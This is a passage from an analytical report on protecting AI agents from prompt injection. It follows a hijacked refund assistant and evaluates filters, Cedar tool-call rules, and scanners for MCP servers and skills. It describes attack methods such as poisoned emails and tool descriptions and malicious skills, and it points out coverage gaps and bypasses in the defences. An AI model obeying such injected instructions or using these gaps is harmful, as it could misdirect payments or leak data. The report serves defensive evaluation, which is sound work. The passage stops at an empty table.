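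An editing filter also has trouble with the refund email, because "We have changed banks, and these are our new details" is an ordinary business sentence that reads the same whether a genuine supplier or a thief wrote it. A classifier trained to spot instructions has no way to spot a false fact. That would require checking the contract, and perhaps telephoning the pottery firm. Microsoft makes a related point in presenting a common format for rules on agents, saying that classifiers "often only see isolated text" and don't automatically have information about which tool is about to run.

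### What the main filters inspect

A classifier's accuracy matters only for text that reaches it. The three large cloud companies differ most on material from outside.

| Filter | User's request | Documents and tool results | Tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | Yes | Documents; tool results in preview, for certain tools | Not among its four checkpoints |
| Google Model Armor | Yes | Common office files; results of MCP tool calls on supported Google servers | Let through unchecked on those servers |
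| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes, with tags on some routes | Only what the developer submits or tags | Only what the developer submits |

Microsoft offers Prompt Shields in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft says one part checks what the user types, and another looks for hidden instructions in third-party content such as emails and web pages. In an agent, filters can run on the user's input, the planned tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The filter on the tool's response matters most for the refund assistant, because the supplier's email arrives in that response.

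This is also the less finished part of the product. Microsoft labels its agent guardrails, including the checks on tool calls and responses, a preview, and they cover only agents built in its Foundry Agent Service. In a set-up guide, Microsoft warns that the preview has no service-level agreement and isn't recommended for production workloads. Yet Microsoft advertises controls "at every stage of agent execution" on its product page.

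The tool checks also work only with tools that support them. Microsoft lists eight, including Azure AI Search, SharePoint and Bing, and states that the controls won't take effect for others. MCP is not on the list, so if the marketplace connected its mailbox through an MCP server, the email would enter the context unchecked even with the check configured. The feature is in preview and the list may grow, so customers should check the current version.

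An agent's guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so strict settings on the model don't protect an agent whose own settings are lax. Agents also can't yet use the option that flags an attack without blocking it, which would let a company count false alarms on live traffic before it turns on blocking. When the filter blocks a tool's response, the agent stops.

Prompt Shields has a feature called Spotlighting, which rewrites documents in a special encoding so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's request. Spotlighting doesn't look for attacks, and it is in preview, off by default and unavailable for agents.

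Model Armor extracts and checks text from PDFs and Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. It also screens part of the traffic to and from Google's own MCP servers. Google Cloud says this covers tool calls, their results, ready-made prompts and tools' error messages, but not lists of tools or "resources" (files and other data that a server offers). The tool lists include tool descriptions, so a poisoned description would reach the model unchecked. This gap is less serious on Google's servers, because Google runs them and presumably writes the descriptions. It would be serious if a customer assumed the same coverage for a third party's server.

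Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately, with no record of the conversation, and it doesn't decode encoded text. It would also check the supplier's email and the contract separately, so nothing would compare the two bank accounts.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) leaves more to the developer. Its Bedrock Guardrails checks prompts and model outputs but not the model's reasoning, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. Developers can limit the check to part of a prompt by tagging that part, as AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains. AWS suggests that an application that retrieves documents might need to check only the user's input, not search results or conversation history.

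The name "user input" is misleading for those tags, because a developer who took it literally would check the employee's request and skip the attacker's email. HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, which appears to reproduce an AWS article, advises putting the same tags on retrieved documents and data from outside services. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a study guide on a personal blog, warns that with two of Bedrock's methods for calling a model, the prompt-attack filter checks nothing unless the text is tagged. A team could therefore turn the filter on and get no protection from it.

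Check Point quotes a detection rate above 98 percent for AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard, but that rate applies at best to text the filter receives. A buyer should ask the same questions here: whether that text includes tool results and tool descriptions, how long a document can be, and which of these features are still in preview.

### When the document is too long

Length limits vary widely. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the direct interface to Prompt Shields accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents totaling no more than 10,000 characters. Ten thousand characters is roughly 1,700 English words, and many contracts are longer. Model Armor's limit for prompt injection screening is 65,536 tokens, the units into which models break text, which Google Cloud equates to about 262,000 characters. An older version of the same Google Cloud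 page gave a limit of 10,000 tokens, so test results from before the change may not describe the current product.

Prompt Shields returns an error for text that exceeds its length limit, according to TrueFoundry, whose gateway avoids this by sending at most 9,500 characters at a time. The AISIX gateway also splits long text and checks each piece in a separate call, according to its guide, *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*.

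Splitting a long document lets the filter check all of it, but the filter checks each piece without the context of the others, and false alarms add up. A 200,000-character contract becomes 20 pieces. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless pieces, and the errors were independent, about one in ten harmless contracts of that length would set off a false alarm.

Model Armor can report a match even in text that exceeds its limit. If it finds no match in that text, it returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found", according to Google Cloud. A program that blocks only on "match found" would then let the text through without a complete check. A safer program treats a skip as a failed check and splits the document. Model Armor does not scan files over 4 MB.

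Content can also go unscreened when the filter is down. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that, according to Google's documentation, Google's Vertex platform can skip screening and continue if Model Armor is unavailable. That would be the same fail-open behaviour as Copilot Studio's default.

### Retrieval permissions

A company can also limit which documents an agent can load. Retrieval permissions restrict the agent's search results to documents its current user can open. If the employee handling refunds can't read the payroll, the agent can't load it for that employee, even if an email contains instructions to do so.

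This protects secrecy well if the permissions are sensible and the agent uses the employee's rights. If the agent logs in with a broad account of its own, the employee's limits no longer apply. And if someone shared a folder with the whole company by mistake, every employee's assistant can open it too.

Retrieval permissions don't protect the agent from a poisoned document that the user is allowed to read. The employee is allowed to open the supplier's email because handling it is part of the job. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot described earlier, also stayed within the user's access. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar attack, in which an agent queries Dataverse, a Microsoft store for business data, with the permissions of the analyst it works for. Someone outside the company has changed the description of an approved tool, and the new text redirects the agent. The query respects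 the analyst's permissions and the outgoing call goes to a server on the company's approved list, so each action is legitimate on its own.

Permissions limit the damage, because a hijacked agent can leak only what its user could read. But the agent could still send a payment to the wrong account without reading any secret documents.

Reading rights also don't show who wrote a document. A shared folder to which any supplier can upload may have strict reading rights and still be full of strangers' text. For injected instructions, it is more useful to know who can add to the collection, which ordinary search permissions don't show.

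### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four filters adaptively, meaning that the attacker could change the attack after seeing how the defence responded. Attack success rates were above 90 percent against three of the filters, including Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent against the fourth, PIGuard. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

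These figures come from October 2025, and Google has changed Model Armor since then. The researchers also gave the attacker more feedback from the filters than an outsider would normally get. They did not test Prompt Shields, Bedrock Guardrails or Lakera Guard. The Protect AI filter in the study was a public detector from 2024, so the result doesn't measure the suite that Palo Alto Networks, which bought the company, now sells. Still, the three filters with public designs were all small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks, and any untested product built the same way would probably have the same weakness.

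Nasr and colleagues also explain why a stricter threshold wouldn't have helped much. Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful, so a filter could not have flagged them without also flagging a lot of ordinary text. The invoice in the table above presents the same problem, since it ranks below two harmless texts.

The same filters can do well against cruder attacks. In the fixed tests by Wang and colleagues, PromptGuard cut the success rate of one set of conspicuously worded attacks on GPT-4o from 38.6 percent to 0.1 percent. On a more plainly worded set from the same collection, it cut the rate only from 34.4 to 33.8 percent. A vendor that tested only on the first set could truthfully report near-perfect protection.

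Models can also resist injected instructions without a filter. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted adaptive attacks in 66 percent of scenarios with all outside filters off, while three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted in about 1 percent.

Argon resisted in 66 percent of scenarios after up to 320 attempts per scenario, and in 87 percent within the first 150. After the full number of attempts, the earlier Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in only 1 percent of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10 percent, so progress has been quick. The attacker's strength also matters a great deal. When weaker models attacked, Argon resisted in 97 to 100 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts.

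The test was harsh in one respect, because the attacker's goal was always a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring job. A model that would refuse to steal money might still make a harmless call, so Argon could do better against real theft. But Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps to cause harm. They work at Google DeepMind and tested no OpenAI or Anthropic models, so a buyer can't use the study to determine which company's model is safest. The results do suggest that a business running one of the cheap open-weight models needs outside protection more than a business running Argon does.

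The researchers did one small run with Google's external defences switched on. The attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had resisted almost no attacks without those defences. This run doesn't show how much of the difference came from the defences, because the attacker was also weaker and had only 25 attempts, and the scenarios came from an older collection with openly malicious goals. Measuring their effect fairly would require repeating the same test with only the defences changed, which the study doesn't do.

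### A fixed check on the way out

A filter can also check the model's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access code, into a model's standing instructions and had an adaptive attacker try to extract them. They compared nine set-ups, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

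One defence, a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the standing instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attempts, or 30,000 in total, so the smaller figure may refer to each of the two set-ups that included this check.) Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, for example by telling it never to reveal credentials, failed within 300 rounds of ten attempts. The filter on the attacker's input failed first, after 39 rounds, but the researchers had built it themselves and it was not a commercial product.

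A fixed check is appealing because no text it reads can change its rule. It is also much simpler than an input filter, because it only has to look for three secrets, while the filter has to recognize attacks that can be phrased in endless ways.

But both the filter and the scoring searched for exact text, so a reworded secret would have passed the filter and then counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses leaks in altered form. The zero therefore shows that the filter reliably blocked exact copies, but not how much information got out in other ways.

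The task was also narrow. The attacker was the user, typing directly to the model, and the defender knew in advance which strings to protect. In the refund attack, by contrast, the instructions arrive in a supplier's email, and the harm is a payment that contains no secret. A list of forbidden strings can stop an assistant from sending out a known password, but it can't block a payment to the wrong bank account unless someone has written a rule about bank accounts. The researchers also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions, which is better still where possible.

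Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools. That is a reason to discount the recommendation more than the measurements, which any competent team could repeat.

### One layer of several

The cloud companies claim less in their technical pages than in their advertising. Google Cloud's product page, *Model Armor*, promises "comprehensive protections against prompt injection". Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* warns that the product may miss attacks or flag legitimate prompts, and tells customers always to add other layers of validation. AWS writes that guardrails reduce the likelihood of a successful injection, and recommends several layers of input cleaning. The vendors thus argue that a filter makes attacks harder and that other controls should deal with what gets through.

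The claim that filters stop crude attacks is partly supported. The PromptGuard results show that they stop some, and even Nasr and colleagues call filters a useful but limited part of a broader defence. It is much less clear how much harder filters make a determined attack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so their 90 percent figure doesn't show how much money or time an attack would take.

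The best evidence for combining defences is a side experiment by Deep and colleagues. They combined all their defences except the output check and ran 5,000 attempts. Twenty-three leaked something, but by the paper's scoring none of those answers contained a complete secret. On its own, each of the model-reliant defences had eventually failed almost completely. Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that companies should use several kinds of defence and not depend on the model's own resistance.

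Nasr and colleagues found that stacking more filters did not solve the problem. Two classifiers trained on similar attacks are likely to miss the same malicious email, so a marketplace that already has one filter would probably gain more from a control that works differently, such as a limit on which accounts the assistant can pay, than from a second filter.

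## Fixed rules on which tools an agent may call

A marketplace can set rules for which payments its refund assistant may make and have ordinary software check each payment against them. Like the fixed check on a model's output, this check doesn't depend on recognising the supplier's email as an attack.

AWS sells a service of this kind, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why the rules sit outside the model. A rule in the model's instructions fails if an email tricks the model, because the model itself has to enforce the rule. A separate program carries out each tool call, so a check there works even when the model has been tricked. AWS also advises against putting the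 checks in each tool's code, because auditors would struggle to find them all.

### From tool call to verdict

AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a $450 refund through the system.

1. The assistant sends its tool call to the gateway, giving the tool's name, an order number and the amount. A token, which is a digital record of the user's login, travels with the call.
2. The gateway combines the two into a request that states who is asking, which tool they want, which gateway they are using and what inputs they have given.
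3. A rule engine compares the request with the company's rules. Each rule either permits or forbids something, and all are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules.
4. If any forbid rule matches, the engine refuses the call. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the call goes through. If nothing matches, the engine refuses.

A tool that no rule covers is blocked by default. Forbid rules override permit rules, which guards against later mistakes. For example, if a marketplace forbids refunds to closed accounts and someone later permits all staff to issue refunds, refunds to closed accounts are still blocked.

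The gateway also applies the rules when the agent requests the list of tools. It leaves out any tool that the rules would always block, so the model never receives that tool's description.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, which makes its checks fast and repeatable. In *NOMOS* (2026), a research system that also turns written policies into fixed checks, a decision took 3 microseconds on average. By comparison, Copilot Studio's callback gives an outside vendor one second to decide.

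### Four tests of one refund rule

The example rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund when the username is "John" and the amount is less than 500. If no other rule covers refunds, it gives these results.

| Call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| John refunds $300 | Allowed | The user and the amount both match |
| John refunds $700 | Refused | The amount is too high, and no other rule permits it |
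| Another user refunds $300 | Refused | The rule names only John |
| John makes ten refunds of $499 | All ten allowed | Each is under the limit, though together they come to $4,990 |

AWS describes this rule as a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule uses "less than", so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mismatch would do little harm, but it shows how easily a rule can differ from the sentence it was based on.

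While the rule is in force, no email can get a $700 refund through the gateway. No content filter offers as firm a guarantee. But the rule doesn't restrict which bank account receives the money. If the supplier's email hijacks the assistant while it is working for John, and the assistant sends $300 to a thief, the engine will apply the rule correctly and the gateway will allow the payment.

### Rules that look back over a session

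The ten small refunds get through because Cedar evaluates each call separately. Stopping them requires a running total. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls in the same session.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes an example budget that forbids a transfer if the session's transfers over the past five minutes, including the current one, total 3,000 or more. Applied to John's refunds, it would allow six, worth $2,994, and block the seventh. After five minutes the assistant could start again. A company can choose a longer window, up to 24 hours according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

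A bigger gap is that each total covers only one session, and the program calling the gateway supplies the session's ID. AWS warns that its similar limit on the number of calls is therefore not a security control against a determined caller, who can reset the count by starting a new session. A hijacked model may not be able to do that itself if the surrounding program sets the ID. But if that program opens a new session for every email, ten malicious emails would get ten separate budgets. AWS says in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that the engine can't enforce a cap across a customer's sessions. The marketplace would need to keep that total somewhere else, most obviously in the payment system, which handles every refund.

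Rules that cap a total are also easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap that counts only completed transfers. If an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, all three pass because none has finished when the engine checks the others. A cap that counts requests would refuse the third. AWS's pages are inconsistent about whether a refused attempt counts as a request. If it does, one mistaken attempt at a huge refund could use up the budget for legitimate refunds. A customer can check which applies with a short test.

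For the hijacked refund, another rule from the same AWS page is more useful than a budget. It permits a transfer only to an account that a named lookup tool returned earlier in the session. The marketplace could require the payment account to match the one from the contract lookup. The rule would then block an account number that came only from the email or a poisoned memory note. The contract system would have to return the account number as a separate field, not within the text of a PDF. A thief who could change the contract record would still get past the rule.

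AWS can analyse Cedar rules mathematically to find contradictions, but InfoQ reports that this analysis doesn't work on rules that refer to past events. Changing such a rule also ends every active session that relies on it.

### Who is asking

To apply the refund rule, the engine has to confirm that the request comes from John. The model could write "John" in a tool call as easily as any other name, so the engine takes the name from the login token instead. AWS points out that the model can't invent or alter the token's contents. The model does choose the refund amount, so the rule has to limit it.

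Vendors of agent identity products supply and manage these credentials. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* describes one arrangement for an agent that answers questions about a company's data. A login service checks the user and issues a token. Before a tool call reaches the rule engine, another program checks which tools the user's role allows and issues a narrower token for the data server, valid only for that user's part of the business. A company can also use similar tokens to control whose stored notes an agent may read.

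The marketplace has to decide whose identity the assistant should carry. If it carries John's, it can do whatever John can do, including work unrelated to refunds. If every employee's assistant shares one login called "refund-agent", the engine can't tell John from anyone else. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) proposes two sets of rules. In the first, the data's owner limits what anyone may do with it. The second can only tighten those limits for a particular agent. Whoever builds the refund assistant could then remove its access to payroll, but couldn't grant it anything the owner had withheld.

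Even a perfect identity system establishes only whose login is in use, and a hijacked assistant still carries John's.

### Calls that never reach the engine

AgentCore's rules apply only to traffic that goes through its gateway, which an agent's built-in tools can bypass. If the refund assistant can run commands and has the payment system's password, it can contact the payment system directly, and no Cedar rule will apply.

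Millstone and colleagues deal with this by keeping the password on the gateway's side, so the agent has nothing to log in with and the payment system would reject a direct call. Testers can learn more about a deployment by trying to issue a refund with the agent's own credentials, bypassing the gateway, and checking whether the refund goes through than by reading the deployment's rules.

According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a company can connect its engine in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them, so even a rule marked "active" blocks nothing. This mode is useful for testing rules on real traffic, and enforcement is the default. But if a team forgets to switch back after testing, calls that the log shows as refused will still go through.

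### When a language model drafts the rules

Few compliance officers know Cedar, so AWS lets them describe a rule in English and has a language model translate it into Cedar. Software then checks that the translation refers to real tools and inputs, and looks for logical faults. It would catch a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", which is impossible, or one that covers both orders under 100 and orders of 100 or more, which is every order.

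AWS's validation can't catch a rule that is logically sound but means the wrong thing, such as a draft with 5,000 where the original policy had 500. AWS says the validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant" and tells customers to compare each draft with the original sentence. Customers also need to check the units, because if the payment tool counts in cents, "less than 500" means less than $5.

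*AutoCedar* (2026) tested how well a language model writes Cedar rules in 200 cases. When the model wrote the rules directly, they matched an independently prepared correct version in 132 cases. With AutoCedar, the same model's drafts had to pass a verifier that compared them with an approved plan of what the rules should do, and 178 matched. In the completed runs, every remaining mismatch came from the plan. These figures don't measure AWS's drafting tool, which has its own checks, but a failure rate of about one in three for unchecked drafts is a good reason for a person to review them.

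People usually notice quickly when a rule is too strict, because a legitimate refund fails and someone complains. A rule that is too loose causes no complaints, and recording decisions on ordinary traffic can miss it too, because that traffic may contain nothing the rule should have stopped. The marketplace therefore needs some test calls that ought to fail, such as John's $700 refund, and should rerun them whenever the rules change.

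AWS's analysis can show whether an edit loosens a rule. In one of AWS's examples, an editor adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. The exception now applies less often, so an order for 73 limited-edition items would get a discount that the old rule denied. The analysis reports the new version as "more permissive", even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter.

### Filter scores inside a rule

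Some policies depend on what a text means, which Cedar can't evaluate. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), rules have been able to use scores from AWS's content filter since June 2026. For example, a rule might forbid a call if the filter scores its text above 0.4 for prompt attacks.

The rule compares the filter's score with a fixed threshold of 0.4, but the score can vary for the same input. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) sent the same violent sentence in Japanese four times, and the gateway blocked it three times. He suspects that the score was moving around the threshold. A rule that depends on a filter has the filter's error rate, even if other rules in the same file don't use a filter.

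The protection a filter rule gives also depends on the rules it is combined with. Jinno added a rule that permitted everything so that normal requests could get through, which left the filter as the only thing that could stop a call. That was fine for a demonstration, but the marketplace would do better to keep its narrow refund rule and add the filter as an extra reason to refuse. An attack that the filter missed could then lead only to a refund that the narrow rule permits.

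When one of Jinno's filter conditions couldn't be evaluated because of how he had written it, the gateway refused the requests, including harmless ones. So it failed closed, at least for this kind of error. The rule system in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) instead lets a call through if the check itself crashes, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work.

### How much of a policy can become rules

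Rules are only worth buying if they can express what a company cares about. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) begins with a review of 80 benchmarks, or standard test sets, for the security and safety of agents. In 61 percent, the designers gave the agent no safety requirements. In another 24 percent, they gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", which are too vague to turn into a check on a tool call.

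The researchers then went line by line through the policies for three benchmarks that test agents with a narrow job. Two of the benchmarks came with a policy. The third, about medical records, had none, so the researchers had language models write one. The researchers judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74 percent). Simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it, were enough for 88 of those 93 (95 percent). The other five needed something more complicated, such as tracking the order of events.

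The 74 percent depends heavily on who wrote the policy. The share was 86 percent (59 of 69) for the two existing policies and 60 percent (34 of 57) for the machine-written one. The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned things like tone, invented facts and common sense. One barred an airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgement.

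Hong and colleagues also ran agents with and without the checks. Both versions had the full policy in their instructions.

| Job and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
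| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, the violations in the second column necessarily fell to zero, because the same code that counted violations now blocked them. It is more informative that task success didn't fall. The gains for the in-car and medical agents were statistically significant, but those for the airline agent could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a refusal with an explanation lets the agent try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models by now, and newer ones probably break fewer rules without the checks.

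Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda got a less favorable result when they tested a system based on the one their company runs, using four models and simulated office systems in 3,621 trials. The system uses Cedar and also removes protected records and fields from tool results. The share of runs in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through, fell from 57.6 percent to 0.2 percent. But the share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 percent.

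Part of that drop was probably work that the agents had completed by breaking the rules. Useful work done without a violation rose by about 22 percentage points. When a call is refused, Hong and colleagues' system identifies the requirement the agent broke, while Redpanda's hides the reason. Hiding it gives an attacker less to learn from, but a legitimate agent then has to guess what it did wrong. Neither study tested the effect of this difference. Despite the filtering, four answers revealed a protected value that the agent had worked out without receiving it.

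### Progent under attack

Most of these tests used agents that made mistakes or users who asked for too much. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested injected instructions against Progent, an open-source research system that applies rules to each tool call's name and inputs. A language model drafts Progent's rules for each task and may revise them as results come in, whereas AgentCore's rules are fixed, so the test is weak evidence of how well AgentCore would do.

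The researchers used simulated banking, team-chat and office tasks and ran everything three times. They took the standard attack from an existing benchmark and wrote the adaptive attack themselves, with Progent's design in mind.

| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
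| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |

Oddly, the attack did worse after Narisetty and colleagues tailored it to the defence. They warn that their changes may have made the injected text less persuasive to the agent, so the 2.6 percent may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The agent also ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and every attack in the office tasks failed even without protection. Without those tasks, the averages are about 39, 6 and 4 percent. Progent still helped a lot, but these numbers can't be compared with the 90 percent that Nasr and colleagues reached against content filters, because Nasr's team used much stronger attacks.

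With Progent on, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Hong and colleagues saw no such loss, perhaps because they wrote their checks by hand, while in this test the same small model that ran the agent also drafted the rules. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they had some reason to hope for a good result, but they are frank about these drawbacks.

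They did not test an attack that uses only permitted tools, such as the $300 refund to a thief, and they say this is their next experiment.

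## Scanning tool servers and skills before an agent uses them

Amazon's Cedar rules take effect when an agent calls a tool. By then the model has read the tool descriptions, and perhaps a skill's full instructions. Scanners inspect this text, and often the code that comes with it, before the model reads it.

### Descriptions that give orders

*MCP-38*, a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol doesn't check the free text in a tool's description or in the notes attached to its input fields (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

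Suppose the marketplace connects its refund assistant to an outside server that converts currencies. The tool's description accurately explains the conversion, then adds that the agent must email the supplier's bank details to a certain address before any refund. The model finds this order in the same place as its genuine instructions for using tools, so it may well obey. The poisoned description would then cause harm through the company's own email tool, even if the agent never called the currency tool. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of where MCP defences belong, explains that poisoned descriptions can cause harm through otherwise legitimate tools.

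A malicious skill can carry its attack in a bundled script or in its written instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarizing spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The skill contains no program, so a scanner that checks only code would find nothing wrong.

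Attackers used malicious skills on a large scale in early 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had suddenly become popular, and people shared skills for it on a public site called ClawHub. In February the firm Koi Security described a campaign there called ClawHavoc, in which attackers disguised malicious skills as useful ones and tricked users into running harmful commands during installation. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and later raised the count to 824 as the site grew. Some of these skills stole passwords, and others gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer.

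In its first count, Koi found that about one skill in eight was malicious, but it took that count during an active campaign on one site. Another team, cited by Yang and colleagues, confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. Several skill hubs, as these sites are called, now scan the skills people publish.

### How findings become a verdict

The simplest scanners search for patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Others add a language model, which can also interpret instructions to the agent. Yang and colleagues read the source code of several scanners and describe how each one reaches a verdict from individual findings.

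Cisco's skill-scanner first applies pattern rules and traces how data moves through a skill's scripts. It can then put the skill's contents into a single prompt and ask a language model for further findings. The model can add findings or raise a finding's severity, but it can't remove anything the rules found. One finding rated "high" or "critical" is enough to block the skill.

NVIDIA's SkillSpector also begins with rules. Three language-model checks then examine each file for problems such as a mismatch between the skill's stated purpose and what it does. Another language-model pass reviews all the findings, including those from the rules, and drops any it can't confirm. SkillSpector adds up the severity scores of the remaining findings, increases the total if the skill contains executable scripts, and advises against installation if the result reaches a threshold.

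Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that works in three stages. The agent reads and searches the files to learn what the project is for, compares the skill's description with its code, and then reviews its own findings to remove false alarms. The product starts with a score of 100 and subtracts a penalty for each remaining finding. It gives no verdict, so Yang and colleagues treated a score of 60 or less as a block.

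The same findings can therefore lead to different verdicts:

| Findings | Cisco skill-scanner | NVIDIA SkillSpector | Tencent AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rated high | Block | Depends on the total score | Block |
| Two rated medium | Pass | Depends on the total score | Block |
| One rated high, which a later language-model review rejects | Block, as there is no such review | Pass, if nothing else remains | Pass, if nothing else remains |

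Adding a language model to Cisco's rules can only make the scanner stricter. Adding one to NVIDIA's rules can make that scanner stricter or more lenient, because the model may discard more findings than it adds.

### Scanners for MCP servers

In *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026), Zha, Li and colleagues tested their own analyser, SCAN-MCP, against four alternatives. SCAN-MCP locates the code behind each tool and asks a language model how an outsider's input might reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. Ordinary software then discards the model's implausible suggestions.

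The researchers ran all five analysers on the same 100 servers, sampled from a collection of 10,121. They then tried to reproduce each reported flaw on an isolated machine and counted it as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurred.

| Analyser | Flaws reported | Flaws confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model without SCAN-MCP's other steps | 126 | 64 | 51% |
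| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep, a rule-based code checker | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| Cisco mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Cisco's mcp-scanner got a result of zero in a test that suited it badly. Zha and colleagues were looking for mistakes in non-malicious servers, but they ran the scanner in a mode that checks whether a tool's code matches its description. A carelessly written tool can match its description and still be unsafe. The study didn't test poisoned descriptions, so the zero isn't evidence of how well the scanner finds them. Tencent's tool suited the task better, though Zha and colleagues used version 2.6, and Yang and colleagues later tested version 4.1.14.

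The last column shows how many reports were right, not how many flaws each analyser missed. Nobody knows the total number of flaws in the 100 servers, but comparing the results of two analysers gives an upper limit on the share SCAN-MCP found. Excluding flaws that involve several tools, SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard both found the same 27 flaws, SCAN-MCP alone found another 78, and AI-Infra-Guard alone found 43. There were therefore at least 148 real flaws, and SCAN-MCP found 105 of them, or at most 71 percent of the total. A company would find more flaws by running both analysers, but it would also have more false reports to check.

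SCAN-MCP also confirmed 19 flaws that arise only when an agent uses two or more tools in sequence. For instance, one tool may save a file that another later uses without checking it. When the researchers ran only the last tool in each sequence, they couldn't reproduce any of the effects. A scanner that checks tools one at a time would therefore be unlikely to report these flaws.

### Counting threats on a list

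Shen and colleagues compared five MCP security products, including AI-Infra-Guard, by counting how many of the 38 threats on their own list each one covers. They write that the five together cover at most 18, but their table lists only ten different threats as covered. Either way, the products leave most of the list uncovered, including indirect prompt injection.

Shen and colleagues report no attack tests behind these counts and don't explain how they decided that a product covers a threat, so they presumably relied on its documentation. Rostamzadeh and colleagues, who made a similar table, say they count a threat as covered if a product could reasonably be expected to detect, block or limit it, whether or not anyone has measured how often it does.

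By that standard, Cisco's MCP scanner covers poisoned tool descriptions. But when King and colleagues tested it with its language-model analysis turned off, its pattern rules did no better than chance. A buyer can use a coverage table to rule out products that lack a relevant feature, but would need an attack test to choose among the rest.

### Six skill scanners on 1,477 skills

Yang and colleagues tested six skill scanners in November 2026, four that public hubs use and two that they don't. The test set had 1,477 skills, 886 malicious and 591 harmless. The paper's abstract gives the total as 1,147, apparently by mistake, since 1,477 matches both the list of datasets and the results.

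The table shows some of the combinations the researchers tried. Qwen3.6 is an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers, and GPT-5.4 is a commercial model from OpenAI.

| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
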